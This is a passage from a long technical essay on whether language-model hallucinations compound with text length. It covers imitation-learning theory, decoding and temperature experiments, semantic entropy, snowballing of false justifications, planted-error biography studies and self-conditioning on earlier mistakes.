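Razied thinks a cure would require a dataset of human corrections to models' mistakes, many times larger than the internet. The rebuttal's author replies that a model might only need to learn to correct small deviations before they grow, and that human language may already contain enough of the patterns of human thought to teach this, but admits that this is speculative. Post-training already gives assistants some training on their own prefixes, which base models usually lack. In the interview, LeCun describes how people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust it.

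### Theorems from imitation learning

Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. The expert is the human writer, each token is an action, and the preceding text is the situation in which the writer chose it. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. This method has a well-known weakness in robotics. A driving system trained this way sees few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road, because the expert seldom drifted there.

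Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the classic bound. Suppose that, in situations the expert reaches, the learner departs from the expert with probability ε per step. Over H steps, the chance of at least one departure is at most εH. If each step is worth up to one point and the learner never recovers from a departure, it loses at most H points, so the expected loss is at most about εH². With ε at 0.1 per cent, that is at most 10 of 100 points over 100 steps, and 40 of 200 over 200 steps.

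Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that this quadratic growth can occur even in an environment with only three states. In the worst case, as in LeCun's formula, the learner can't recover after its first error, but the bound measures the total loss, not the probability of a run without errors. This worst case only partly fits language models, because a false birthday doesn't make every later sentence false, and a writer can often recover. When recovery is easy, the loss grows only linearly with length if the learner acts for itself during training while the expert supplies the right action in each situation the learner reaches. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, uses this method, and Razied's dataset of corrected mistakes would be its equivalent for text.

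Foster and colleagues then showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the growth without any such corrections. The older analysis trained the learner by counting its wrong actions, but language models minimise the logarithmic loss. With that loss and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and R is the highest total score for one run. The length H doesn't appear. If a whole answer scores 1 or 0, there are a million candidates and δ is 1 per cent, then 15,000 demonstrations limit the shortfall to about 1 per cent, whether each is 100 tokens long or 10,000.

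The proof counts whole runs, whereas the older one counted individual steps. The learner and the expert encounter the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is acting. The average error per token must therefore shrink as the demonstrations get longer. If e is 1/(100n) for texts of n tokens, (1 − e)ⁿ stays at about 99 per cent for every n, so LeCun's exponential decline disappears.

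This result requires the model to use the same weights at every position, as transformers do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with length. The total score must also stay bounded, which is reasonable for marking an answer right or wrong but not for counting its false claims. If each step earns its own point, the bound grows in proportion to H.

Human writers don't always choose the same next word, so the version of the result for an expert whose choices vary fits language models better. When the total score is bounded, this version still doesn't depend on length, but the shortfall can shrink much more slowly, so cutting it tenfold can take about 100 times as many demonstrations. When each step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

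Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate expert networks of the same design. The imitators' shortfall didn't grow significantly with length for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did in a small language task where the model had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the task itself, because longer sequences require a more complex expert. The size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with length.

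The theorem also doesn't help much with arbitrary facts. To represent every possible assignment of birthdays to a million people, Π needs 365 to the power of a million candidates, a number whose natural logarithm is 5.9 million. The bound then guarantees nothing until the data contain about 47 birthday notices per person. A model with a good memory could do much better than the bound guarantees on the birthdays it has read.

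### When no candidate fits

Language models most clearly fail the condition that one of the candidates must match the expert exactly, because no network of limited size can represent the distribution of all the text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which it calls misspecification. It compares the model that training selects with the best candidate, using the squared Hellinger distance from each model's distribution over whole texts to the real one. Next-token training can select a model whose distance is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

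Suppose, for example, that texts are 1,000 tokens long and one in 100 is garbled. Model A matches the ordinary texts exactly but predicts the garbled ones badly, with an extra loss of 2 per token. Model B predicts garbled text well but is slightly wrong on everything else, with an extra loss of 0.01 per token. On average, A's extra loss is 0.02 per token and B's is about 0.01, so training selects B. But A would have gone wrong on only one text in 100, while B's extra loss adds up to 10 over a whole ordinary text, which makes a typical one about 22,000 times less probable than it should be.

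This is the kind of error amplification LeCun warned about, but it has a different source. Both models generate one token at a time, and A does so almost perfectly. The amplification comes from how one was selected over the other in training, and it is already in the learned distribution.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token can suffer this growth with length. A different statistical method avoids it, so the data contain enough information, but that method is impractical to compute. They also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth for a simplified class of autoregressive models. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from H to H/K for any fixed K.

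The growth also depends on the kind of misfit. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss avoids it if some candidate is close to the real distribution in χ² divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large when a model gives far too little probability to texts that people do write. Model A fails this test because of the garbled texts. Web text also contains many oddities, so developers can't assume that any candidate passes.

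## Experiments that change the decoder and keep the model

If fabrication came mainly from random draws, a model would fabricate far less under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. To test this, experimenters keep the model's weights and the questions fixed, generate answers at several temperatures or with several truncation rules, and count the false claims. A false claim produced by greedy decoding can't be the result of an unlucky draw. The decoder may still have caused it, because greedy decoding can miss a more probable whole answer, as it missed "October 12" in the birthday example. When the answer is a single token, though, greedy decoding always returns the most probable answer.

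### Two questions under two decoders

Suppose we ask a model for the target of sotorasib, and it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. We also ask who wrote the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. Here the model gives 0.2 to Nicholas Sparks, who wrote it, 0.5 to Gayle Forman and 0.3 to a third author. With these invented numbers, the error rates are:

| Question | Probability of the truth | Error under greedy decoding | Error under plain sampling | Error added by sampling |
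|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib | 0.6 | 0% | 40% | +40 points |
| *The Best of Me* | 0.2 | 100% | 80% | −20 points |
| Average | 0.4 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

The error rate under plain sampling is the error rate of the most probable answer plus the change that sampling makes. For the film, sampling lowers the error rate, because a random draw sometimes produces Sparks and greedy decoding never does. Temperatures between 0 and 1 give error rates between those of greedy decoding and plain sampling. At 0.5, the model errs about 31 per cent of the time on sotorasib and 89 per cent of the time on the film.

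Averages can hide these effects. If a test has two questions like the film one for every question like the sotorasib one, both decoders err exactly two thirds of the time, even though the choice of decoder changes the error rate on every question. A flat average does show that changing the temperature doesn't reduce the overall error rate on that set of questions, but sampling may still cause some of the errors.

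### The improbable tail

Plain sampling can also draw an unsuitable token where the model is almost certain. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, and the network gives each some probability. If every unsuitable token has a probability of one in 100 million, their combined probability is 0.1 per cent. The chance of drawing at least one of them in 500 tokens is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. This is LeCun's arithmetic with e at 0.1 per cent, but here changing the decoder removes the risk. Greedy decoding never picks these tokens, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes them as long as better tokens make up 90 per cent of the probability.

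Raising the temperature increases the tail's share of the probability. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one good token has 99.9 per cent and the tail splits the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly. At 0.7, the tail's share drops below one in a million. At 1.2 it rises to about 2 per cent, and at 1.5 to about 32 per cent. Real tails are less uniform, but the example shows why an experiment that stops at a temperature of 1 may show almost no effect while one that continues to 2 shows a collapse.

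A bad draw from the tail doesn't always produce a fabrication. In the middle of a sentence, it often produces nonsense, which a reader will notice. A bad draw is more dangerous in a date or a name, where one wrong token can make a fluent sentence false.

Truncation can't remove falsehoods that are likely under the model. If a model gives all 365 possible birthdays equal probability, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps 329 of them. At most one of those is right, and the true date may be among the 36 discarded.

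### Tightening the truncation within a sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) measured how much truncated sampling contributes to factual errors in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They had base models of five sizes, all trained on the same text, continue short factual prompts. They checked whether each named entity in the continuations, such as a person or place, appeared in the relevant Wikipedia article. In the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, 33.3 per cent of entities failed this check under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, and 20.9 per cent failed under greedy decoding. In the smallest, with 126 million parameters, the figures were 63.7 and 48.6 per cent.

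Greedy decoding therefore left 63 per cent of the measured error in the largest model and 76 per cent in the smallest. Larger models may gain more from greedy decoding because their most probable answer is more often true.

These rates are only rough estimates of fabrication, because a true name counts as an error if the article doesn't mention it. On a sample of 200 continuations, the measure correlated at −0.77 with an expert's judgements of factuality. In the largest model, about 16 per cent of greedy continuations ended in repeated text, compared with 0.1 per cent under top-p sampling. Some of greedy decoding's advantage may therefore come from making fewer new claims.

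Lee and colleagues wanted the accuracy of greedy decoding without the loops. They reasoned that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence, where almost any continuation can still be true. "Samuel Witwer's father is" isn't false yet, but "a Lutheran minister" makes it so. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers p as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence,

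p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where λ sets how fast p falls and ω is its minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the decoder uses 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 at the next full stop.

In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings gave an entity error of 42.1 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for ordinary top-p sampling and 39.9 per cent for greedy decoding. The share of continuations ending in repetition was 7.1 per cent, compared with 33.1 per cent for greedy decoding. The method thus achieved most of greedy decoding's gain in accuracy over top-p sampling with much less repetition, though its entity error was still higher than greedy decoding's.

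Lee and colleagues also examined the errors that the largest model made under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The model named Gayle Forman as the author of *The Best of Me*. Forman is another American novelist who writes similar books, and Lee and colleagues attribute such mix-ups to wrong associations between names that appear in similar contexts in the training text. The claim about Witwer's father was also a greedy output.

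### Temperature sweeps on newer models

Lee and colleagues' models had no post-training and are now old. More recent sweeps reach conflicting conclusions, largely because researchers selected the questions differently. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and small Llama and Qwen models, on questions from three public collections, with no documents to consult. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in at most five tokens. Every model became less accurate as the temperature rose, and the small Llama models in some cases lost over 60 per cent of their accuracy.

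Fastowski and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Renze and Guven, who found no significant effect on accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1.6. But Fastowski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of 0, so sampling could only do harm, as with the sotorasib question. Their results show how easily sampling can lose a fact that the model's most probable answer gets right. They can't show how many errors remain under greedy decoding, because the selection excluded those errors. The results also include temperatures well above 1, where unlikely tokens are sampled much more often.

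*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) didn't find the same decline in its temperature sweep. On forecasting questions, a model's accuracy stayed within about one point of 37 per cent up to a temperature of about 1.6. Over the whole sweep, from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement among its repeated answers fell from 66 to 30 per cent. Since the model changed its answers more often without becoming less accurate, it must have been replacing one wrong answer with another, or gaining right answers on some questions as often as it lost them on others. At 2.0, accuracy dropped to 33 per cent and 8 per cent of the outputs were malformed. Losing 8 per cent of answers at random would by itself reduce accuracy from 37 to 34 per cent, so malformed outputs may account for most of the drop. However, forecasting differs from recalling facts, because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set.

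Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested recall more directly in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. A model fails a question if it gives none of the documented answers or adds a wrong one. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed 26.69 per cent of the questions at a temperature of 0 and 27.79 per cent at 1, a difference of 12 questions. Across four recent open models, temperature did not significantly change how often they gave all the documented answers.

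Removing the random draws left about 96 per cent of the Qwen model's failures on this test. Model size had a much larger effect. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 8.5 per cent with 397 billion. Abstentions also count as failures, so not every failure is a fabrication. The nearly equal totals with and without random draws could also hide gains on some questions and losses on others.

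Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for the majority of models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* tests 35 open models on questions about documents in the prompt, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about people or things that the documents never mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. In 53 per cent of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, fabrication was lowest at one of the three higher temperatures.

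That comparison is lopsided because it sets a temperature of 0 against the best of three higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect and each setting were equally likely to come out best, one of the higher temperatures would do so about 75 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0 came out best 47 per cent of the time, nearly twice the 25 per cent expected by chance. The data therefore give no good reason to think that greedy decoding generally increases fabrication.

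The effect of temperature was small compared with the differences between models. At a temperature of 0 with the shortest documents, DeepSeek-V3 fabricated answers to about 29 per cent of the trick questions, and choosing its best temperature lowered this only to 26.5 per cent. Even two identical servers running the same Qwen model at a temperature of 0 differed by more than 2 points. Across models, the lowest rates at any temperature ranged from 1.2 per cent for GLM 4.5 to 78 per cent for a small Granite model. With long documents, models also fell into endless repetition up to 48 times as often under greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) as at a temperature of 1.

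Recent surveys don't reflect this evidence. *Hallucinations in LLMs* attributes confident errors to low temperature, while Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, blame high temperature and top-p sampling. Both cite *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), which proposed top-p sampling as a remedy for dull, repetitive and incoherent text. It didn't measure how often models state false facts at different temperatures. *Hallucinations in LLMs* also cites a 2019 paper by Stahlberg and Byrne for greedy and beam search, but that paper is about machine translation. Neither survey supports its claim about temperature with a test of factual accuracy.

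### Repeated sampling as a measurement

Random draws can also help researchers find out what a model has learned. Under plain sampling, the share of runs that give an answer estimates the probability the model assigns to it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. If the model had given any one date a probability of 0.9, it would have produced three different dates less than 3 per cent of the time. The answers therefore suggest that its probability was spread over many dates.

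Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used to detect confabulation in 2024, turns this idea into a number. The researcher asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the probability in group k. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. Pesaranghader and Li give an example in which four answers say that a bank's profit rose and one says that it fell. The entropy is then 0.50, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all five agreed, and it is 1.10 for Kalai's three birthdays.

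The entropy estimate depends on how many answers the researcher draws. Ten answers can't give an entropy above 2.3, even if the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and the true entropy is 5.9. A small sample can also miss disagreement. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.74, all ten draws will produce that answer about 5 per cent of the time.

A temperature below 1 makes the model look more certain than it is, and a temperature above 1 makes it look less certain. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally reduced the share of questions on which all the answers had the same meaning, but they didn't consistently make hallucinations easier to detect. Extra variety can reveal a competing answer, but it can also add differences unrelated to whether the first answer was true.

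Disagreement is therefore evidence of uncertainty in the learned distribution, but it doesn't show which answer is right. In the sotorasib example the most common answer is true, and in the film example it is false. (Systems can use disagreement to vote or abstain, but that means choosing among whole answers.)

### The same false answer every time

Repeated sampling can't detect an error the model makes on every run. If a model gives Gayle Forman a probability of 0.99, nearly every sample will contain her name, and the semantic entropy will be close to 0. Pesaranghader and Li warn that entropy measures fail completely on such high-confidence errors. They recommend checking the model's calibration as well, which requires a set of questions with known answers.

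For these errors, it makes almost no difference whether the decoder samples or picks the most probable token, because the false answer dominates the learned distribution for that prompt. The model may still have learned the fact. Simhi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can repeatedly answer a question correctly, then give a false answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt.

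A long answer can contain many claims, so errors may recur even when most of the text is right. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied documents, eight times per question. On average, 2.77 per cent of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, yet for 94.7 per cent of the questions, at least one of the eight responses contained a hallucination. Questions with hallucinations in at least five of the eight responses accounted for 76.6 per cent of all hallucinations.

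The concentration of faulty responses implies that the model was much more likely to err on some questions than on others. If the risk were equal on every question, each response would need a 31 per cent chance of a fault for 94.7 per cent of questions to have at least one faulty response. Questions with five or more faulty responses would then account for only about 14 per cent of the faulty responses. But Li and colleagues counted responses with any hallucinated token, and didn't check whether the same false claim recurred. Some questions may also require more figures than others, which gives the model more chances to get one wrong. The facts were in the supplied documents, so these errors are failures to use a text correctly, and may not recur in the same way as an invented birthday.

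## Experiments that edit or resample the text already written

Greedy decoding prevents unlucky draws but not commitment, because a greedy decoder also builds on its own first words. To test for commitment, experimenters keep the model, decoder and topic fixed and plant or remove an early error in the text already written.

### Checking a false claim without the answer before it

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, removed the earlier text. They asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed 12 one-way flights and asked whether they connected two cities. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify its answer. For example, GPT-4 answered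 that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. (The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime.)

The researchers then opened a new session and asked only about the justification, such as whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of its own false justifications and ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say these false justifications result from snowballing. They think the model produces them to stay consistent with an earlier mistake, since it usually gives the right answer when that mistake isn't in the prefix.

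The earlier mistake was usually the first word. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67 per cent of cases, and ChatGPT in 98.40 per cent. But finding a route or testing a large number for factors takes many steps, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that, for large enough inputs, a transformer can't do this in the single pass that produces one token. Once a model has answered "No" when asked whether a prime number is prime, the natural justification is a factorisation into smaller numbers, which is false for any prime.

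Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question moved the reasoning ahead of the answer. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4 to 3.9 per cent, and ChatGPT's from 60.1 to 9.4 per cent. The senator questions are the most relevant to fabrication because the facts have to come from training. GPT-4 got 435 of those 500 questions wrong when it answered directly and none when it reasoned first. The instruction contains no information about senators, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors.

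The models did repeat some false claims in a new session. GPT-4 again said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, which he hadn't. It reaffirmed about a quarter of its false claims about senators, and ChatGPT reaffirmed 63 per cent of its false factorisations. Commitment to earlier text isn't needed to explain these errors, because the models gave the same false answers when that text was absent.

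Raising the temperature made little difference to GPT-4's error rate, which was 83.4 per cent at 0, 82.5 per cent at 0.6 and 81.7 per cent at 0.9. Sampling can't help much if the wrong first word has a high probability, and after that word the justification is likely to be false at any of these temperatures.

The high error rates partly reflect the choice of questions. Every number in the first set was prime, and the right answer to every question in the other two sets was "No". Random guessing would get half of them right, so GPT-4 must have favoured the wrong answer in each set. If the numbers had been composite, the same bias would have made it look accurate. The right answer to the follow-up questions about factors was also always "No", so a model that tended to deny divisibility would appear to recognise its mistakes. The drop in errors on the senator questions is harder to explain by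 such a bias, because "No" was the right answer both times and GPT-4 gave it only after reasoning.

These were models from 2023. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 don't usually have to give a verdict in the first word, but they can still make a mistake while reasoning and build on it. GPT-4 did this when Zhang and colleagues told it to reason before answering. Of its 58 remaining errors, 55 involved a claim that it rejected in a new session.

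### Planting an error in the first sentence

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people under greedy decoding. They then made the first sentence false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o continued from both the original and the altered sentence, and an automatic checker marked each claim in the continuations. The table shows the percentage of claims that the checker could support.

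| Version | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Altered | 83.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

After the alteration, about one more in every seven claims in the first sentence was false. Precision, the share of supported claims, fell by only half a point in the second sentence and was slightly higher over the rest of the biography. Continuations of the altered sentence contained slightly fewer claims, an average of 58.6 compared with 60.4.

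In one example, the altered first sentence placed the Cleveland radio presenter Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati. Without retracting the false city, GPT-4o wrote in the next sentence that he was best known for a long-running show in Cleveland, and in the last sentence called him one of Cleveland's most iconic radio personalities. The new version also omitted a wrong birth date that had appeared in the original, which shows that planting one error can happen to remove another.

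Zhao and colleagues also looked for signs of error propagation in unaltered biographies. They coded each claim as 1 if it was false and 0 if it was supported, and calculated the correlation between each claim and the ones after it. For neighbouring claims, the correlation was about 0.1 in GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and 0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. For claims two or more places apart, it was close to zero. They subtracted each biography's average error rate, so differences between famous and obscure people don't distort the result. However, the correlation doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because splitting a sentence into separate claims can turn a single mistake into two neighbouring ones.

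A correlation of 0.1 can mean a large increase in risk when errors are rare. If 9 per cent of claims are false and each claim depends only on the one before it, then with that correlation a claim is false about 18 per cent of the time after a false claim and 8 per cent of the time after a true one. This may be why Chakrabarti's factor of up to 1.71 seems much stronger than a correlation of 0.1.

But the effect on the whole biography is small. In the same example, the overall error rate would be about 8.1 per cent instead of 9 per cent if a false claim didn't raise the risk for the next one. The effect also reaches nearly its full size within two or three claims, so it can't explain an error rate that keeps rising over hundreds of words.

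### Why longer biographies contain more errors

The error rate keeps rising as the text gets longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5 per cent of the claims were supported, compared with 92.2 per cent at 200 words and 90.5 per cent at 500. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography were as accurate as a 100-word biography, about 89.5 per cent of the claims in the remaining 400 words would be supported. The decline was smaller for descriptions of 140 things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

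Errors by the checker may account for some of this. It searched for each claim on a Wikipedia page and then, if necessary, in Google results. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 89.3 per cent of 786 claims. Longer biographies contain more minor details, which are harder to find online even when true, so the checker may wrongly reject more claims in long answers than in short ones.

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether a long prefix was responsible. They asked GPT-4o for a biography with a first section on early life, which varied in length, and a second on career, which was always about 200 words. As the first section grew from about 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section went from 92.50 to 92.26 per cent. When the first section covered personal life instead, career precision rose slightly, from 92.49 to 92.79 per cent.

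This is also evidence against errors spreading through an answer. Other things being equal, a 400-word section contains about four times as many false claims as a 100-word section. If those claims made the model less reliable in general, the career section should have been less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to "facts exhaustion", meaning that a model states its more reliable facts first and then has to fill the remaining space with less certain ones. To test this, they had GPT-4o write one answer of about 400 words on a person's early life and another on the person's career. They compared these with two answers that each gave about 200 words to both topics, in opposite orders, so that answers were about the same length and each topic received about 400 words in each condition. Precision was 86.0 per cent when each answer kept to one topic and 88.3 per cent when it covered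 both. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5 to 85.4 per cent.

These gains show that the length of the whole answer matters less than how much the model has to write on one topic. But the prompts for the two mixed answers requested the same material in a different order, so the model could repeat the same safe facts, and both copies would count as supported. In a single long section, the model has to find new facts or pad. That fits the hypothesis, but Zhao and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-4o to check whether it had run out of reliable facts.

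One of their examples fits the idea poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he served as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly dated his promotion to 2009. The shorter version had already covered this event, so the model hadn't simply moved on to a more obscure one.

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern within single answers in an earlier study, *Know When To Stop*. They measured how cleanly a biography divides into true claims followed by false ones. For each possible dividing point, they averaged the share of true claims before it and the share of false claims after it, and they took the highest average as the drift score. If the first four claims are true and five of the next six are false, the score is at least (1 + 5/6)/2, or 0.92. Across 500 biographies,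 Llama 2 70B averaged 0.78. GPT-4 scored almost the same, although it was more accurate overall.

Because the score uses the best dividing point, it can be well above 0.5 even when true and false claims come in random order. Spataru and colleagues therefore compared the scores with those of randomly shuffled claims and found a significant pattern in over 40 per cent of Llama's biographies. The drift often began early: in 37 per cent of the biographies, the best dividing point fell within the first tenth of the claims.

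A drift score can't show whether a model ran out of facts or committed itself to an early error, because both predict true claims first and false ones later. One biography correctly called Steve Cummins a rugby player and then made up his clubs and international honours. The model may have had nothing reliable left after "rugby player", or an early wrong detail may have led to the rest. Zhao and colleagues' experiments favour running out of facts as the explanation for GPT-4o, but nobody altered Llama's prefixes in the drift study.

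Spataru and colleagues changed what Llama wrote as it went along. For each sentence, they generated five candidates and kept the one most consistent with other biographies that the model had written of the same person. This raised the share of true claims from 44.6 to 53.3 per cent. Llama continued from the sentences they kept, but choosing sentences this way would have raised accuracy even if it had no effect on later ones. They also let Llama consult a question-answering system, hoping that correct information would make the text that followed more accurate. With one question allowed, accuracy was 43.9 per cent, slightly below the original 44.6, largely because Llama couldn't handle the other system's mistakes.

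### Why snowballing is strong in some answers and weak in others

Zhang and colleagues found that one wrong word often led to a false justification, while Zhao and colleagues found that a false sentence did almost no damage to the rest of a biography. These results are compatible because the harm from an error depends on how many later claims rest on it and how often the model stays consistent with it.

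If a model answers "No" when asked whether a prime number is prime, any factorisation it offers in support will also be false. Most facts in a biography don't depend on each other in this way. If Harrison Ford's birth date is wrong by a year and a day, his age at certain events may also be wrong, but the titles of his films don't change. If two of 60 later claims depended on the date and the model got both wrong as a result, precision over the rest of the biography would fall by only about three points. A wrong city for Trivisonno could have affected many more claims, but GPT-4o returned to Cleveland straight away.

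Changing a person's profession would be a harder test. If the first sentence called a lawyer a doctor, most of the later text about their career would depend on that error. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate such changes from small changes to dates, so large effects in a few biographies may not be visible in their average.

The planted errors also differ from errors a model makes itself. GPT-4o had usually just written the correct version of the sentence, so the true facts about the person were likely to have high probability and could compete with the false claim. A model's own errors are more likely to concern things it hasn't learned well. If the person is obscure, for example, the model may have no reliable facts with which to correct the error. Zhao and colleagues ran the altered-sentence test only on GPT-4o, and a weaker model might recover less often.

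Commitment to an answer therefore does the most harm when the model must give a verdict immediately. Reasoning first helps because the model gives its verdict after working through the question. For a list of separate facts, the main problem seems to be that some of the facts are unreliable to begin with.

### Redrawing one token at a time

Instead of planting a sentence, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested alternatives that the model itself might have written. At each token in an answer from GPT-3.5, they kept the text up to that point and substituted up to ten alternative tokens in turn, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent. They sampled 30 continuations for each alternative and recorded the final answers, which show how the probability of each final answer changes as the text grows.

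One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens or so, the most common final answer among the continuations was Robin Tunney, which is correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all the continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The model next placed Sara in a film she wasn't in. Writing "Robin" at the same point would have led to a very different set of answers.

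The original answer came from greedy decoding and was false, even though the true answer was the most common among the sampled continuations. The decoding method alone therefore caused the error, much as greedy decoding chose "March" and missed "October 12" in the invented birthday example.

However, a fork doesn't make errors more common under plain sampling. Suppose a model writes "Robin" with probability 0.4, which always leads to the right answer, and "Mia" with probability 0.6, which always leads to a wrong one. The chance of a wrong answer is 60 per cent before the model writes the name and either 0 or 100 per cent afterwards, which still averages 60 per cent. The fork makes an uncertain answer look certain, so a reader who sees only the last few tokens can't tell how doubtful the answer was earlier. Committing to a name can also lead the model to make further false claims, such as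 the one about the film.

Forks were common in some tasks and rare in others. Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers and found at least one in 32 per cent of answers to HotpotQA, the set of multi-step factual questions that included the one about the actress. The figure was 63 per cent for joining the last letters of names, 43 per cent for a broad multiple-choice exam and zero for a coin-flipping puzzle. Each task had only about 30 questions, because analysing one answer took about a million tokens. The results also come from one older model, and a fork can lead to a true answer as well as a false one.

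Models don't always follow the text they have already written. On a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation whose result was 8.9 metres per second squared, the correct answer. It then gave the result as 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth, instead of the value its equation produced. For the first digit, 9 had a probability of 54 per cent and 8 had 29 per cent.

### The first token of a false claim

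If a false name or date begins at a fork, the model's uncertainty should be highest at the first token of that name or date. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found this pattern in answers from four open models (three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B). Human annotators had already marked the false or unsupported stretches of each answer, typically six to eight tokens long. Snel and Oh measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each position.

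They tested how well this spread separated hallucinated tokens from ordinary ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated token looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false stretch and only slightly above 0.5 for the later ones. After "Mia" in a false sentence, for example, a model may give "Sara" a probability close to 1, just as it would in a true one.

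This fits commitment, since the later tokens follow with high confidence from an uncertain first one. But names and dates often begin with an uncertain token even when they are true, because a sentence can mention many different people or years. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with ordinary tokens at various positions, but not with the first tokens of true names and dates. Most of the tasks also included a document in the prompt, so some of the marked stretches were misreadings of that document rather than facts invented from memory. The signal also varied a lot between answers, which limits its use as a warning.

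### Conversations full of earlier mistakes

A long record of errors can affect a model differently from a single planted error, which may do little. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total. The prompt listed words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to the total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

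Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error couldn't make the next turn wrong simply by carrying over. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because the model is trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a history of wrong sums makes more wrong sums likely.

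The largest models without a reasoning stage, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors grew. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not become less accurate, even when every earlier reply was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced the loss of accuracy in models that don't reason first.

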